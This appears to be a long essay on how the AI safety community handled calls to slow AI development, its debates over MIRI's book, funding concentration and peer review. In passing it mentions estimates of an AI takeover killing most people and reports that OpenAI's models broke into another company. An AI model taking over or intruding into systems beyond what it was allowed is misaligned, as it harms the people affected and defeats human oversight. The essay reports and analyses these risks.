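In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI development, an idea that parts of the AI safety community had hardly been willing to discuss four years earlier. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, agreed with another writer that there had been a "quasi-taboo" on it. In her caricature of the conversations around her, people spend fifteen years trying to design a godlike AI of perfect goodness, then give up because it is too hard. When someone suggests trying to stop the dangerous kind of AI instead, they reply that this would mean coordinating a great many people, and that they aren't delusional.

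Grace's first guess was that slowing AI was "probably" wise, but she mainly wanted people to think about it before dismissing it. She objected that the same people who met enormous technical difficulties with enthusiasm treated political ones as a reason to stop. She also warned that the community was large and that she had seen only her own part of it.

### Why people dismissed the idea

Many people thought that slowing down meant losing a race to somebody less careful. Grace replied with a simple game. Two sides each decide whether to build powerful AI, which costs one unit. If only one side builds, it takes ten units from the other. But if anybody builds, there is also a 50 per cent chance that everything is destroyed and both sides lose ten. Your average result is then:

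| | The other side holds back | The other side builds |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0 | −10 |
| You build | −1 | −6 |

The best choice in the game depends on the danger. With these payoffs, each side should always build if the chance of destruction is below 45 per cent, and never build if it is above 90. In between, each should do whatever it expects the other to do. Grace stressed that she had made the numbers up, and extinction is obviously worse than losing ten times the cost of a research project. But the game shows that the conclusion "we can't slow down because of the race" depends on an estimate of the risk. In the middle range, it also depends on what each side believes about the other, and the two sides can change those beliefs by talking.

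Another objection was that a campaign for slower progress would betray friends at the AI companies. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expected such a campaign to fail and to make AI researchers see safety people as enemies and Luddites. Grace thought that researchers punishing the campaigners was a practical risk, but that it wouldn't make the campaign a betrayal, because nobody has a moral right to endanger the world undisturbed. Grace added that people outside the AI safety community could do the campaigning.

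She pointed out that the world already slows down many valuable technologies, including nuclear power, human cloning and much of medicine. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year. This is a strange example to use in a case for caution, since it suggests that slowing a technology can be both easy and a terrible mistake.

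### Two accounts of the same climate

On LessWrong, Andrew Critch wrote that Grace's imaginary conversation matched his experience. He had left MIRI around 2017 to return to academia, and had argued ever since that ordinary people can understand the danger from AI. Even suggesting that outsiders might help had felt "fraught". As an example, he cited an earlier post in which he had proposed that a company could show alarming new capabilities to influential outsiders, who could then help to bring in regulation. In a reply that received 139 karma, another user asked why governments would stop dangerous AI when they hadn't even banned experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

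Oliver Habryka saw no taboo in the same thread. Critch's post had itself received about 100 karma, so readers evidently liked it, and the reply had asked the obvious question. Habryka said people suggested coordination all the time but disagreed about which plans would work.

Critch accepted that Habryka believed this, but he had seen one or two dozen people at the core of the LessWrong community call those who worked on AI governance delusional, or treat them that way. He said they were an influential minority. A researcher who had worked at OpenAI found the complaint "hyperbolic and unfair", because AI governance work is all based on the assumption that outsiders can recognise the danger and help. An AI safety researcher in Berkeley added that people in their circles respected governance work.

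They could all have been describing their own experience accurately. Suppose 15 people in a community of 300 think governance is hopeless and say so bluntly. Someone who works with those 15 will hear it every week, while most of the other 285 may never hear it. If the 15 are also people whose respect matters, their colleague will feel a pressure that the others can't see.

People can easily misread disapproval, as happened in this exchange. Habryka had written that many of Critch's sentences sounded "pretty crazy" to him, and Critch took this as an insult to his arguments. Habryka had meant the opinions that Critch attributed to him and to LessWrong, which Habryka didn't recognise as his own. Critch was glad of the explanation but still thought LessWrong was too quick to call views crazy. Habryka agreed that this was plausible.

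One participant who distrusted outsiders noted that it is easy to persuade people that AI is dangerous, but also easy to persuade them that aliens visit Earth. The participant feared that someone who accepts the danger from AI but misses the rest of the argument could make things worse, and gave the example of OpenAI, some of whose founders had hoped to make advanced AI safe by giving it to everybody. Another participant argued from the fraud at FTX that the community had trusted its own members too readily, and that outsiders were perhaps no worse.

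### A letter everyone could sign

Three months after Grace's essay, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It gathered more than 30,000 signatures, according to *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), and drew heartfelt criticism from many people who worked on AI policy. The paper describes the dispute as a sign of a conflict of identity between people worried about the harm AI does now and those worried about what it might do later.

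The letter ended any taboo on the subject, but it was a poor guide to what the signatories wanted. When effective altruists later organised a written debate about pausing AI, they couldn't find anyone to defend a six-month pause. One participant thought people had signed to support positions either stronger or weaker than the letter's. Many also expected the companies to need six months to prepare for their next large training run anyway, in which case the pause would have changed nothing. A shared demand can show politicians that thousands of people are worried, but it is much less useful as a plan if hardly any of those people would have chosen it.

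### What campaigning might do to research

During the same debate, Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, described two futures for the AI safety community. In one, it becomes the place where the smartest young researchers come to talk about how AI models work, as hackers once did with computers. They run experiments for fun, do excellent research, and are ready to staff the relevant institutions when the public demands regulation. In the other, the community resembles the environmental movement, reaching far more people but driving away many of the most competent. Members oppose useful research because it might help AI companies, much as some environmentalists opposed nuclear power, and they push through regulations that make a statement but are full of loopholes.

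Ngo admitted that he was exaggerating, but gave examples. Someone in an AI safety setting had told a friend of his that machine learning researchers were "worse than Hitler". Other people hesitated to pay for ChatGPT because it felt like contributing to the problem. He also quoted a comment suggesting that interpretability research might merely help AI companies look responsible, and feared that such views would spread. He supported some public campaigning and wanted AI development to slow down, but he asked campaigners to consider how they were affecting the community's culture.

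One reply to Ngo reversed his picture. In this version, researchers might make slow progress on interpretability while drawing more talented people into AI, and run out of time. A movement like environmentalism might build broad coalitions and move hundreds of billions of dollars into safer technology. The writer thought that both versions worked mainly by making one side sound attractive, and that people would do better to discuss particular proposals. Ngo answered that he disagreed with campaigners less about policy than about culture, so he had to describe culture.

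Other readers defended the boycott of ChatGPT. One thought it reasonable for people who weren't researchers to avoid funding the company leading the race, and resented Ngo comparing them to the Amish. A former organiser of school climate strikes said the activists he had known took pride in listening to scientists, but he was embarrassed by how many had opposed nuclear power. A third reader said people didn't have to choose, since they could adopt what the activists were right about and leave the rest.

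Ngo's worry is hard to test. The field kept growing as campaigning became more common, but headcounts can't show whether the people Ngo most wanted stayed away, or whether those who came felt free to study what interested them. Ngo also had a stake in how people saw OpenAI. He disclosed it at the top of his comment after another user described how working at Google had made them fonder of advertising for a while and asked him to state his own interest.

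### The argument over a book title

MIRI made the next big public demand. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that the world should stop before anyone creates superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. In Albergotti (2025), *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, Yudkowsky said that some people might be turned off, but somebody had to say what was happening and see how the world responded.

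Soares had already accused many of his allies of cowardice. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he described a dinner where he urged the other guests to tell an elected official what they really thought. The boldest of them suggested that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. Soares thought listeners take a belief less seriously when the speaker seems ashamed of it.

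Soares's main example of timidity was SB 1047, a Californian bill that roughly required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to say plainly that AI threatened extinction, but they chose a milder approach, and the governor vetoed the bill. One drafter concluded that it had been slightly too controversial, while Soares concluded that it had been too mild. He reasoned that nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for annual reports, so politicians assumed the bill was an ordinary attempt to regulate an industry. He recognised that the veto fitted both explanations.

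Soares thought the response to his book was better evidence. He and Yudkowsky had asked about seven national security professionals to endorse it. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one said they had no time. The drafter of SB 1047 admitted that the endorsements were more impressive than expected, but pointed out that bluntness might have failed in 2023 even if it worked in 2025. Someone who praises a book may also be unwilling to vote for a law. Most elected officials declined to comment on the book, and none of the members of Congress who praised it privately would do so in public.

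A review on the blog Astral Codex Ten pointed out that both sides had a convenient belief about publicity. Moderates thought a moderate message would preserve access to government and industry, while MIRI thought the public was tired of careful messages and would respond to a clear one. Each side thought the best tactic was to say what it believed, which it would have done anyway.

Some researchers who were worried about AI disliked the title. Neel Nanda thought the book was probably good on balance, but that the evidence was far too weak to support the roughly 98 per cent chance of disaster it defended. He thought a chance above 20 per cent was easy to defend and already justified many of the same actions. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, expected an AI takeover to kill most people, but thought the chance of it killing literally everyone was perhaps 30 per cent. He also thought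 earlier AI systems might do much of the work of making later ones safe, so nobody would build superintelligence with today's methods. Soares replied that he counted more outcomes as death than Greenblatt did, including one where AI turned people into something as different from us as dogs are from wolves.

Raemon (2025), who helps run LessWrong, answered the critics in *The title is reasonable*. Raemon was less confident than Yudkowsky and Soares but thought their title was probably true, and argued that many complaints were about their tone or claims they had never made. The reply was aimed especially at people who thought the pair had broken a rule of honest discussion, rather than just being mistaken. A similar quarrel followed Clara Collier's critical review in the magazine Asterisk. *Contra Collier on IABIED* welcomed detailed attacks on the book but found hers disappointing.

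Soares was saddened that people who agreed that the world was behaving insanely had responded by listing their differences with him. He wanted them to say, even if they worked at an AI company, that they had more hope than he did, but that nobody should gamble civilisation on it and everyone should stop. His logic was good, because if halting AI is worthwhile whenever the chance of catastrophe exceeds 10 per cent, someone who says 20 per cent and someone who says 98 per cent should both support a halt.

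But people had honest reasons for holding back. Greenblatt said he did so mainly because he wasn't sure he wanted Yudkowsky and Soares to become more prominent as representatives of the cause, a reason that had little to do with the book's contents. Outsiders do treat them as representatives. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), written by the founders of Mechanize, calls the book the nearest thing to a canonical case and makes it the target of its criticism. An ally who endorses the book without reservations may later have to defend arguments she never accepted.

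Drake Thomas gave a more ordinary explanation for the complaints. He saw no need to repeat what his listeners already believed. Since everyone on LessWrong already knew that AI was dangerous, he argued there that imperfect safety plans might work. He told people who just thought AI was exciting that it was insanely dangerous. He agreed that this was a bad habit in writing for the public, who might read only the disagreements.

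Vladimir Nesov, another participant, would support a policy for its likely effects while still pointing out every claim he thought was wrong, including small ones, because small errors add up. This seems the best answer to Soares, because if allies stay silent about their doubts out of loyalty, others can no longer judge from their endorsements how strong the case is. One commenter complained that religious groups act together on 70 per cent agreement while secular ones quarrel over the last 10 per cent. Raemon largely agreed, but did not want to use the complaint as a "moral cudgel" against people who thought the book's campaign was mistaken.

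A demand to take sides makes this separation harder. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* divided the community into people who want their own company or country to build superintelligence first, because they believe somebody will build it, and people who oppose any race to build it. Nanda and Greenblatt had just shown that someone can object to the second camp's arguments without joining the first.

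### Do radicals help moderates?

Some people think allies don't need to agree on a demand, because radicals make moderates look reasonable. Others think radicals make the whole movement look mad. Researchers on social movements call either result a radical flank effect. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, told Transformer that it could go both ways (*Will AI safety become a mass movement?*). Her favourable example was Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. The public disliked the group and it said that it had failed, but its protests drew attention to the issue, and more moderate organisations then won changes in policy.

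One case can't show that the roadblocks caused those changes. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments that tested the idea, one about animal rights and one about the climate, with 2,772 participants in total. Participants in each experiment read the same description of a moderate group, but what they read about a second group in the same movement varied. They supported the moderate group more when the second group used radical tactics, such as destroying property. The moderate group seemed less radical by comparison, and participants identified with it more. Radical demands alone did not have this effect.

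Rogers and three colleagues later looked for the effect outside the laboratory. They surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after a week in November 2022 when the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the motorway around London. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much milder organisation, rose from about 50 to 53 per cent, and it rose more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The researchers had no similar comparison group unexposed to the protests, so other news that month may explain part of this small change.

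Neither study gives much support to the hope that a book like MIRI's will help moderates. The book makes a radical demand by ordinary means, and in the experiments only radical means made a difference. The results apply better to Stop AI, a group willing to break the law, than to PauseAI, which forbids its members to do so. The studies also didn't measure whether lawmakers and AI companies become more willing to listen, which matters most here. Survey respondents can easily tell Friends of the Earth from Just Stop Oil, but Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, fears that politicians may not separate protesters from policy researchers so easily.

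Violence is the clearest danger. In late 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of a threat allegedly made by a Stop AI activist. Stop AI and PauseAI immediately condemned violence, but Transformer noted that a growing movement will inevitably lose some control over what people do in its name.

### When the demand became popular

"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter, appeared in July 2026, and Dario Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" followed on 12 September. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown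 was unnecessary. At the end of the month, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors, days after he had said that the United States would not slow down.

This was a remarkable change from Grace's quasi-taboo, but as with the 2023 letter, many people had accepted a phrase without agreeing on a plan. Amodei wanted to slow down, whereas Krueger and MIRI wanted to stop. An evaluator inside a company need not delay a model at all.

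The change does weaken one old reason for dismissing the idea. People had told Grace that it was practically impossible to persuade AI professors of the danger, let alone the public. Insiders were already revising that view soon after GPT-4. In *How much to update on recent AI governance moves?*, a conversation between Habryka and Soares, one of them said the world was grappling with advanced AI much more than he had expected. Byrnes's prediction that AI researchers would come to see safety people as enemies also looks too sweeping now, since the heads of two leading companies have endorsed some form of restraint.

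It is still unclear whether a slowdown would make anyone safer. A less careful rival might catch up, and the extra time might go to waste. Public support for a slowdown doesn't resolve those questions, especially when much of the American backlash against AI is about jobs and electricity bills. One reviewer of Grace's essay was hesitant about the draft and later judged the essay very influential, but disliked many of the arguments that followed it. The reviewer thought that complaints about copyright, disinformation or lost jobs would also count against many useful technologies that don't threaten anyone's survival.

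People who rejected a slowdown in 2022 and accepted one in 2026 may also have been reasonable both times. Grace published before GPT-4, and long before OpenAI's models broke into another company. New evidence like this may have changed their minds, so the change doesn't show that their earlier opinion came from social pressure.

The disapproval did not silence Grace. She thanked 28 people by name for discussion or encouragement, including Critch, Habryka, Krueger, Jessica Taylor, Nick Beckstead and Matthew Barnett, who together have taken nearly every side in the community's disputes. She found that people tended to move towards her view when she argued with them in person, which suggests that many had avoided the subject without holding a firm opinion about it. But Grace was an established researcher with friends across the field, and a student whom someone called delusional for the same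 idea might have dropped it.

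## How do funders and institutions widen or narrow the range of work?

A student who drops an unpopular idea may be reacting to her colleagues, or she may expect that nobody will pay her to work on it. Funders seldom forbid anything, but researchers guess what a funder likes and propose that.

A hypothetical fund has 100 applicants. Fifty would rather study interpretability and fifty something less fashionable, but 30 of the second group guess that the fund prefers interpretability and propose that instead. The fund then approves a quarter of each kind of proposal, without bias, and so makes 20 interpretability grants and 5 others. Its staff could read the applications and honestly conclude that few people had other ideas.

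Something like this may have happened with interpretability research. Transformer quotes Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, as calling the surge of interest in it "misguided" and blaming the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Two academics, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, gave a milder explanation in 2024, that students need advisers and funders need people to fund. But interpretability was the most popular direction among McLean's 17 experts, so funders may have followed researchers' opinions as much as they shaped them.

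Applicants can also read more into a refusal than the funder meant. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has traditionally tried to fund whatever clears its bar for cost-effectiveness, so an applicant could reasonably conclude from a refusal that her project fell below the bar. But Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) also says that grantmakers' time is scarce, so perhaps nobody looked at the project for long. One forum user had even met people who assumed they should divide their own money or time the way the funder divided its budget.

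### One large funder

Most of Coefficient's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The couple have given away more than $5 billion through it, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, but the foundation has no staff of its own and relies on Coefficient's.

A digest from mid-2026, *AI safety funder bulletin*, gives these estimates for the five largest funders of AI safety:

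| Funder | Gave in 2025 | Expected to give in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | nothing | $250 million |

With the smaller funders in the digest included in the total, Coefficient provided nearly three quarters of the money in 2025 and will provide about 56 per cent in 2026. These figures are rough because some grants appear twice, where one funder gave money to another, and because the totals leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

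The forecast for 2026 is especially uncertain. Coefficient Giving warned in March that its AI giving might not rise dramatically this year, because it might first build organisations that could absorb more money later. If it gave $400 million again and everyone else gave what the digest expects, its share would fall to about a third.

AI safety funding is becoming less concentrated, but the new money doesn't give everyone an alternative. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and a researcher who wants to investigate that company may not want to depend on the foundation's money. Coefficient has also started raising money from donors other than Good Ventures, and they supplied more than $200 million of the roughly $1 billion it directed to all causes in 2025. That makes Coefficient less dependent on the couple behind Good Ventures, but the same staff still choose most of the grants.

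### The Good Ventures withdrawal

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it was leaving "a handful of sub-causes" and would not normally enter new ones in the near future. The cuts made up less than 5 per cent of its annual giving and less than 10 per cent of its giving in any one area. It said that its leaders had stretched themselves too thin and that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. It also said that it was probably passing up significant opportunities to do good, and hoped other donors would take up some of them.

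Berger (2024), in *An update from Good Ventures*, apologised to the grantees on behalf of Open Philanthropy, which he ran, and called such heavy reliance on one funder a "structural risk". Neither organisation listed the areas. Grantees and forum users worked out that they included:

- the welfare of wild animals;
- the welfare of invertebrates, such as farmed shrimp and insects;
- research on whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration, which Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore;
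- some organisations close to the rationalist community, including Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong.

Moskovitz spent hours answering questions under Berger's post. He said each new area drew on his energy, attention, capacity for stress and political influence, and that these were "more finite than capital". He was willing to accept that where he had conviction. But after long thought he still wasn't convinced that insects were a better use of money than chickens, cows or pigs, and he preferred that somebody who cared strongly about insects take over.

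His reasons for leaving the rationalists were more personal. He thought they welcomed people with fringe opinions too readily, and he was tired of discovering that he had paid for a platform for someone he loathed. "I don't want to be responsible for that community anymore," he wrote, even if funding it seemed to do good on balance. Many readers summed up his reasons as fear of bad publicity, and he repeatedly objected to this.

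Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone, thought the change was better described as "blacklisting" than as a reduction in priorities. He said the foundation was ruling out particular methods, associations and conclusions among people who shared its aims. He thought AI risk was too complicated for a funder to decide in advance which conclusions people may reach. The people he knew who studied digital minds, he said, did so because they thought it would help make AI go well. Moskovitz replied that he couldn't get to know every grantee and had already tried making narrower cuts without success. He accepted Habryka's account of a chilling effect, said he hadn't intended one, and promised to try to reduce it.

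Habryka's organisation had lost funding, so he wasn't a neutral critic, and a donor is entitled to stop funding work he doesn't believe in. The cut hurt because there were so few other donors. If a foundation with 2 per cent of the field's money had left the same areas, hardly anyone outside those areas would have changed plans.

The secrecy probably made the chilling effect worse. Moskovitz said he gave few details because each one gave people something else to attack. That is understandable given the hostile reception, but researchers who don't know where the limits are may stay well inside them, as suffering-focused writers might have done under the unpublished guidelines of 2019. If Good Ventures had published a list of its limits, researchers would at least have known that neighboring topics were safe.

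### Did anyone fill the gap?

A few months later, a forum user posted *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* to ask grantees how they had coped. The Navigation Fund had stepped in to fund several animal groups. It promised to support the Wild Animal Initiative through 2026, and to replace Open Philanthropy's funding for the Shrimp Welfare Project when that funding ran out at the end of 2025. Open Philanthropy had provided 80 to 90 per cent of the shrimp group's budget.

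Others had found less new funding. The think tank Rethink Priorities had secured funding for its insect work through 2026, but not for its other projects on invertebrates and wild animals. It had raised some money for research on digital minds, with no long-term commitments. Scientists who studied insect sentience had replaced only part of what they lost. These answers came from groups that had survived and were willing to talk, so they probably make the outcome look better than it was.

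On 1 October 2025, Berger reported that Good Ventures was open to funding work on digital minds again and would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work. The second change bears on an earlier dispute, in which Habryka claimed that Open Philanthropy was very reluctant to fund anything that looked right-wing in American politics, and another user replied only "This is false." Critics of the claim could point to past grants, such as one in 2021 to a criminal justice centre at the American Conservative Union. But the 2025 change implies that Good Ventures had previously considered a narrower range of right-of-centre AI policy work.

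In 2026 Habryka announced a new fund, Lightcone Commons, with initial money from several donors. One of them was Moskovitz.

Most of the areas found some money within about a year, and the largest funder partly changed its mind. But a year is a long time for a small organisation to wait, and nobody has counted the researchers who moved to more easily funded topics in the meantime.

### Letting more people decide

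Worldview diversification is meant to keep a funder from spending its whole budget on one outlook. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the far future matters so much that a dollar spent on it does 1,000 units of good, and a 90 per cent chance that a dollar does the most good when spent on present-day health, where it does 10 units. The expected values are 100 and 9, so to maximise expected value, the funder would spend everything on the far future. Worldview diversification instead gives each outlook its own budget, perhaps in proportion to how plausible it seems. People working on health then keep their funding even if someone produces a larger estimate for the far future.

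Coefficient Giving's leaders choose which outlooks to fund and set the budget for each. In 2024 Good Ventures kept all of its main areas but removed the stranger parts of each, so separate budgets did not protect work on insects. They don't protect a researcher with unusual views about AI either, because she has to compete within the AI budget. Coefficient says it has no single theory of how to make AI go well and is spreading its bets. It also wants to avoid treating grantees "almost like subcontractors", which it considers a common trap for funders with a strategy. Those are good intentions, but outsiders can't easily check whether the grants follow them.

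Coefficient has also closed the team that was meant to compare priorities among global catastrophic risks. Ozzie Gooen, who writes about effective altruism's institutions, was sorry because he didn't know who else could do such large projects. The team's former leader replied that it had never really done that job, and had mostly helped the staff of each programme with their own projects because they knew their subjects better.

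Another remedy is regranting, where a funder gives money to several people and lets each decide alone how to spend it. Manifund, an open platform that works this way, can pay a grant within days. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Manifund made 234 grants in 2025 from about $6 million, averaging roughly $26,000 each. Coefficient's 226 listed AI safety grants averaged about $1.8 million. With regranting, an unknown researcher with a strange idea needs to convince only one regrantor, and because the grants are small, a failed project loses little money.

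Moskovitz had once proposed giving an independent regranter a large endowment. His team told him it was naive to think critics would blame anybody else for the results. Moskovitz gave the example of San Francisco, where many people resented him for supporting a controversial district attorney. He hadn't voted for the attorney, but in 2019 he had made a grant for unrelated work to a group that later supported the attorney. Habryka agreed that an endowment wouldn't protect Moskovitz's reputation, but thought it would still have made funding more diverse.

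The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, uses a procedure called the S-process. Roughly, several evaluators each estimate how much good each applicant would do with its first dollars, its next dollars and so on. Software then allocates each evaluator's share of the budget where that evaluator thinks it would help most, given what the others would contribute.

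This can produce very different results from averaging. If one of five evaluators rates a project 10 and the other four rate it 0, its average is 2, and it loses to a project that all five rate 5. With separate shares, the enthusiast can still pay for it. But the enthusiast may be wrong, so the procedure suits small, reversible projects better than ones that could do lasting harm. Applicants also have to wait. The fund closed its 2026 rounds between April and July and planned to announce recommendations between September and November. Lightcone Commons uses the same procedure but aims to run four quicker rounds a year.

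Habryka said Open Philanthropy had discouraged him for years from trying to diversify funding, and had refused to pay for developing Lightspeed Grants, a programme meant to attract donors other than Tallinn. One reader thought it natural for Tallinn to pay for tools that helped spend his own money. Moskovitz said he was sorry if Open Philanthropy had dissuaded people from diversifying, and accepted much of the responsibility for the lost time.

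A lottery would limit the reviewers' influence more directly. Reviewers would reject proposals that were unsound or dangerous, then draw the winners at random from the rest. Say 30 sound proposals compete for 10 grants, and six are on topics the reviewers find odd. A panel that ranks by taste might fund none of the six. In a draw, two would win on average, and the chance that all six lose is about 7 per cent. Applicants who lost the draw would have no reason to take it as a verdict on their idea. The drawback is that the fund ignores what the reviewers know about which sound proposals are best, and the reviewers still decide what counts as sound. The *AI safety funder bulletin* mentions no funder that uses a lottery, so there is no record in AI safety to judge it by.

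A second donor with different priorities may widen the range of work more than any procedure. Tallinn funds efforts to restrict AI, such as speed limits and off-switches. Macroscopic Ventures, which Jonas Vollmer of the former Effective Altruism Foundation helped set up, funds work on AI welfare and on cooperation between AI systems. People who fail to convince Coefficient's staff can approach either funder.

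### Forums and peer review

Research in most fields has to pass peer review, in which other specialists judge a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. AI safety researchers often skip this and post their work online. Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient is its main funder, attributes this to problems with peer review. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research says even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compares to three years in other fields. Reviewing is also unpaid and tedious, and so many reviewers have used ChatGPT to do it that a leading machine learning conference condemned the practice.

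David Krueger recalls that until recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". If the first alignment researchers had needed academics' approval, the field might have started years later. Instead, they could publish immediately on LessWrong and get detailed criticism within days.

But the forums also have gatekeepers. Researchers who want to join the more selective AI Alignment Forum must earn the trust of existing members, usually by posting good work on LessWrong. Its moderators say that doing alignment research for a living isn't enough. Outsiders who study language models complain that newcomers from the AI safety community reinvent known methods because they pay little attention to mainstream conferences. When Krueger asked researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual places, they said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that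 they didn't know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy.

The first of those answers is the most worrying. Peer reviewers can be slow, careless or prejudiced, but an editor usually picks at least some whom the author didn't choose. Most forum readers come because the subject already interests them, and a specialist who thinks the whole approach is mistaken probably won't read the forum.

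AI companies have a third system, internal review, and it may be the worst for dissent. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that lawyers, communications staff and policy staff checked papers for unflattering implications. Researchers who expected a paper to run into trouble didn't start the project. Another former researcher there said claims about how good AI would be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its dangers.

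Forums and peer review work better together than either does alone. A researcher can post work on a forum early and also submit it to a conference for criticism from strangers. The months of waiting for review matter much less if people have already read the work.

### A code for safety research

In the 2026 paper that found no independent check in any of ten alignment papers, Navaie also proposes a remedy. It is a code of eight principles that journals, funders and laboratories could apply. Researchers would publish their plans and materials, report failures and conflicts of interest, match their claims to their evidence, let hostile outsiders test important results, and keep a list of what they don't know. The duties grow with the stakes:

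| Kind of claim | Minimum duties |
|---|---|
| Early idea | Label conjectures, list the uncertainties, disclose conflicts of interest |
| Result meant to steer research | Plan the analysis in advance, report failures, supply what others need to repeat the work |
| Claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk | Independent replication or hostile testing, a published report on it, an audit of uncertainties |
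| Claim used to justify releasing or governing a system | All eight principles, with documented exceptions for dangerous information |

Parts of the code would help dissenters. At present someone can stop a paper by saying it is too dangerous, without explaining why. Under the code, a committee with at least one independent safety reviewer and one outside expert would have to write down who could misuse the material and how, sign the decision, and set a date or condition for reconsidering it. Anyone could challenge the restriction, and at least half the members of the committee hearing the challenge would be new. Jessica Taylor had no such procedure when somebody discouraged her from publishing a forecast. Navaie also suggests that funders spend 5 to 10 per cent of their safety research budgets on attempts to refute prominent claims.

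Other parts of Navaie's proposal could create a new gatekeeper, because conferences would make some of these duties a condition of acceptance. A company can afford to commission a hostile replication, but a lone researcher with an unpopular result may not be able to. The lighter duties for early ideas would protect her only until she claimed an important finding.

The burden of proof is also uneven. Navaie wants everyone to treat claims of safety as false until they survive serious attempts to refute them. This helps a critic who says that a company's safety method doesn't work, but it is much harder on one who says that the community exaggerates some danger, because that is also a claim of safety. The caution makes sense before the release of a powerful model, but as a rule for publishing research, it would make the second kind of criticism far harder to publish than the first.

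Navaie tested the scoring on eight influential papers, including those that introduced some of the methods AI companies now use to train their models. All eight scored zero for both full reporting and accounting for uncertainty. A conference that strictly enforced the code would have had to reject them, though the papers may have been much worse than they should have been. The scoring also needs work. Navaie writes that independent verification scored near zero everywhere, but his results give it partial marks in three of the four groups of papers. He also calls the eighth principle "epistemic hygiene" in one place and "decision relevance" in another, though these are different things.

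He says nobody has yet shown that the code improves research. A funder could start by paying for independent tests and keeping a public log of withheld results. Neither step requires anybody's permission to publish, and both would produce evidence about whether the code's stricter parts are worth having.

### Should AI safety leave effective altruism?

In his August 2023 reply to Banerjee, MacAskill proposed that AI safety should become a movement of its own. People had worked on global health and farm animals long before effective altruism existed, and they had their own institutions, whereas AI safety had largely grown up inside effective altruism. He worried that it would end up "eating EA". If AI safety had its own groups and conferences, effective altruism could go back to asking how to do the most good, with AI as one answer among several. That would still be valuable if AI progress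 slowed or the case for AI safety proved wrong in important ways.

Anthropic has since distanced itself publicly from effective altruism. Gooen thinks this is safer for both, since FTX's founder had promoted the movement constantly and then disgraced it. Another forum user did not object to the distance but thought people at the company looked shifty when they played down their past involvement. Gooen has also heard several reports of people being refused AI policy jobs because they had been effective altruists. Moskovitz has said that the community is often alien to him and his values, although he remains its largest donor.

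Transformer found that donors with ties to effective altruism still dominated AI safety funding, and often paid for both the programmes that train researchers and the organisations that hire them. People who stop calling themselves effective altruists while keeping the same funders, friends and employers may avoid some prejudice. But outsiders would then find it harder to see that two apparently separate groups share a source of money.

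A split would probably help the students Banerjee described more than it would help AI safety's own dissenters. A student who cares about global health could join an effective altruism group without feeling that she had picked the wrong cause. A separate AI safety movement could attract people who dislike effective altruism's philosophy or politics, and so be more varied in those respects. But its members would all have already decided that AI was the problem to work on, so sceptics like those at the Global Priorities Institute would have much less reason to take part and voice their doubts.

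## How can one object to a colleague's project and still leave the choice to them?

Many disputes begin when one researcher shows another a draft, long before a funder or journal is involved. Suppose Ruth, an AI safety researcher, has built a tool that traces a model's dishonest answers back to the training examples that caused them. Safety teams could use it to make models more honest. AI companies could also use it to find and discard useless training data, and so train a stronger model for the same money. Ruth wants to publish the code, but her colleague Omar thinks that would be a mistake.

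Several people close to effective altruism have written down norms for disagreements like this one. They argued mostly from first principles, so the quality of their advice depends on the quality of their reasoning.

### Raising the objection

*Considering Considerateness* (Schubert, Garfinkel and Cotton-Barratt, 2017) calls people considerate if their treatment of others is "notably guided by how they would like to be treated". The direct benefit is usually small. If Omar is friendly, Ruth has a slightly less unpleasant afternoon. The indirect effects matter more, because his conduct affects his reputation, how far colleagues trust one another, what outsiders think of them, and to some extent how people behave in wider society. Ruth will probably show him her next draft if he talks to her privately and points to the part of the code that worries him, but if he starts by denouncing her online,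 other people may stop showing their drafts to anyone.

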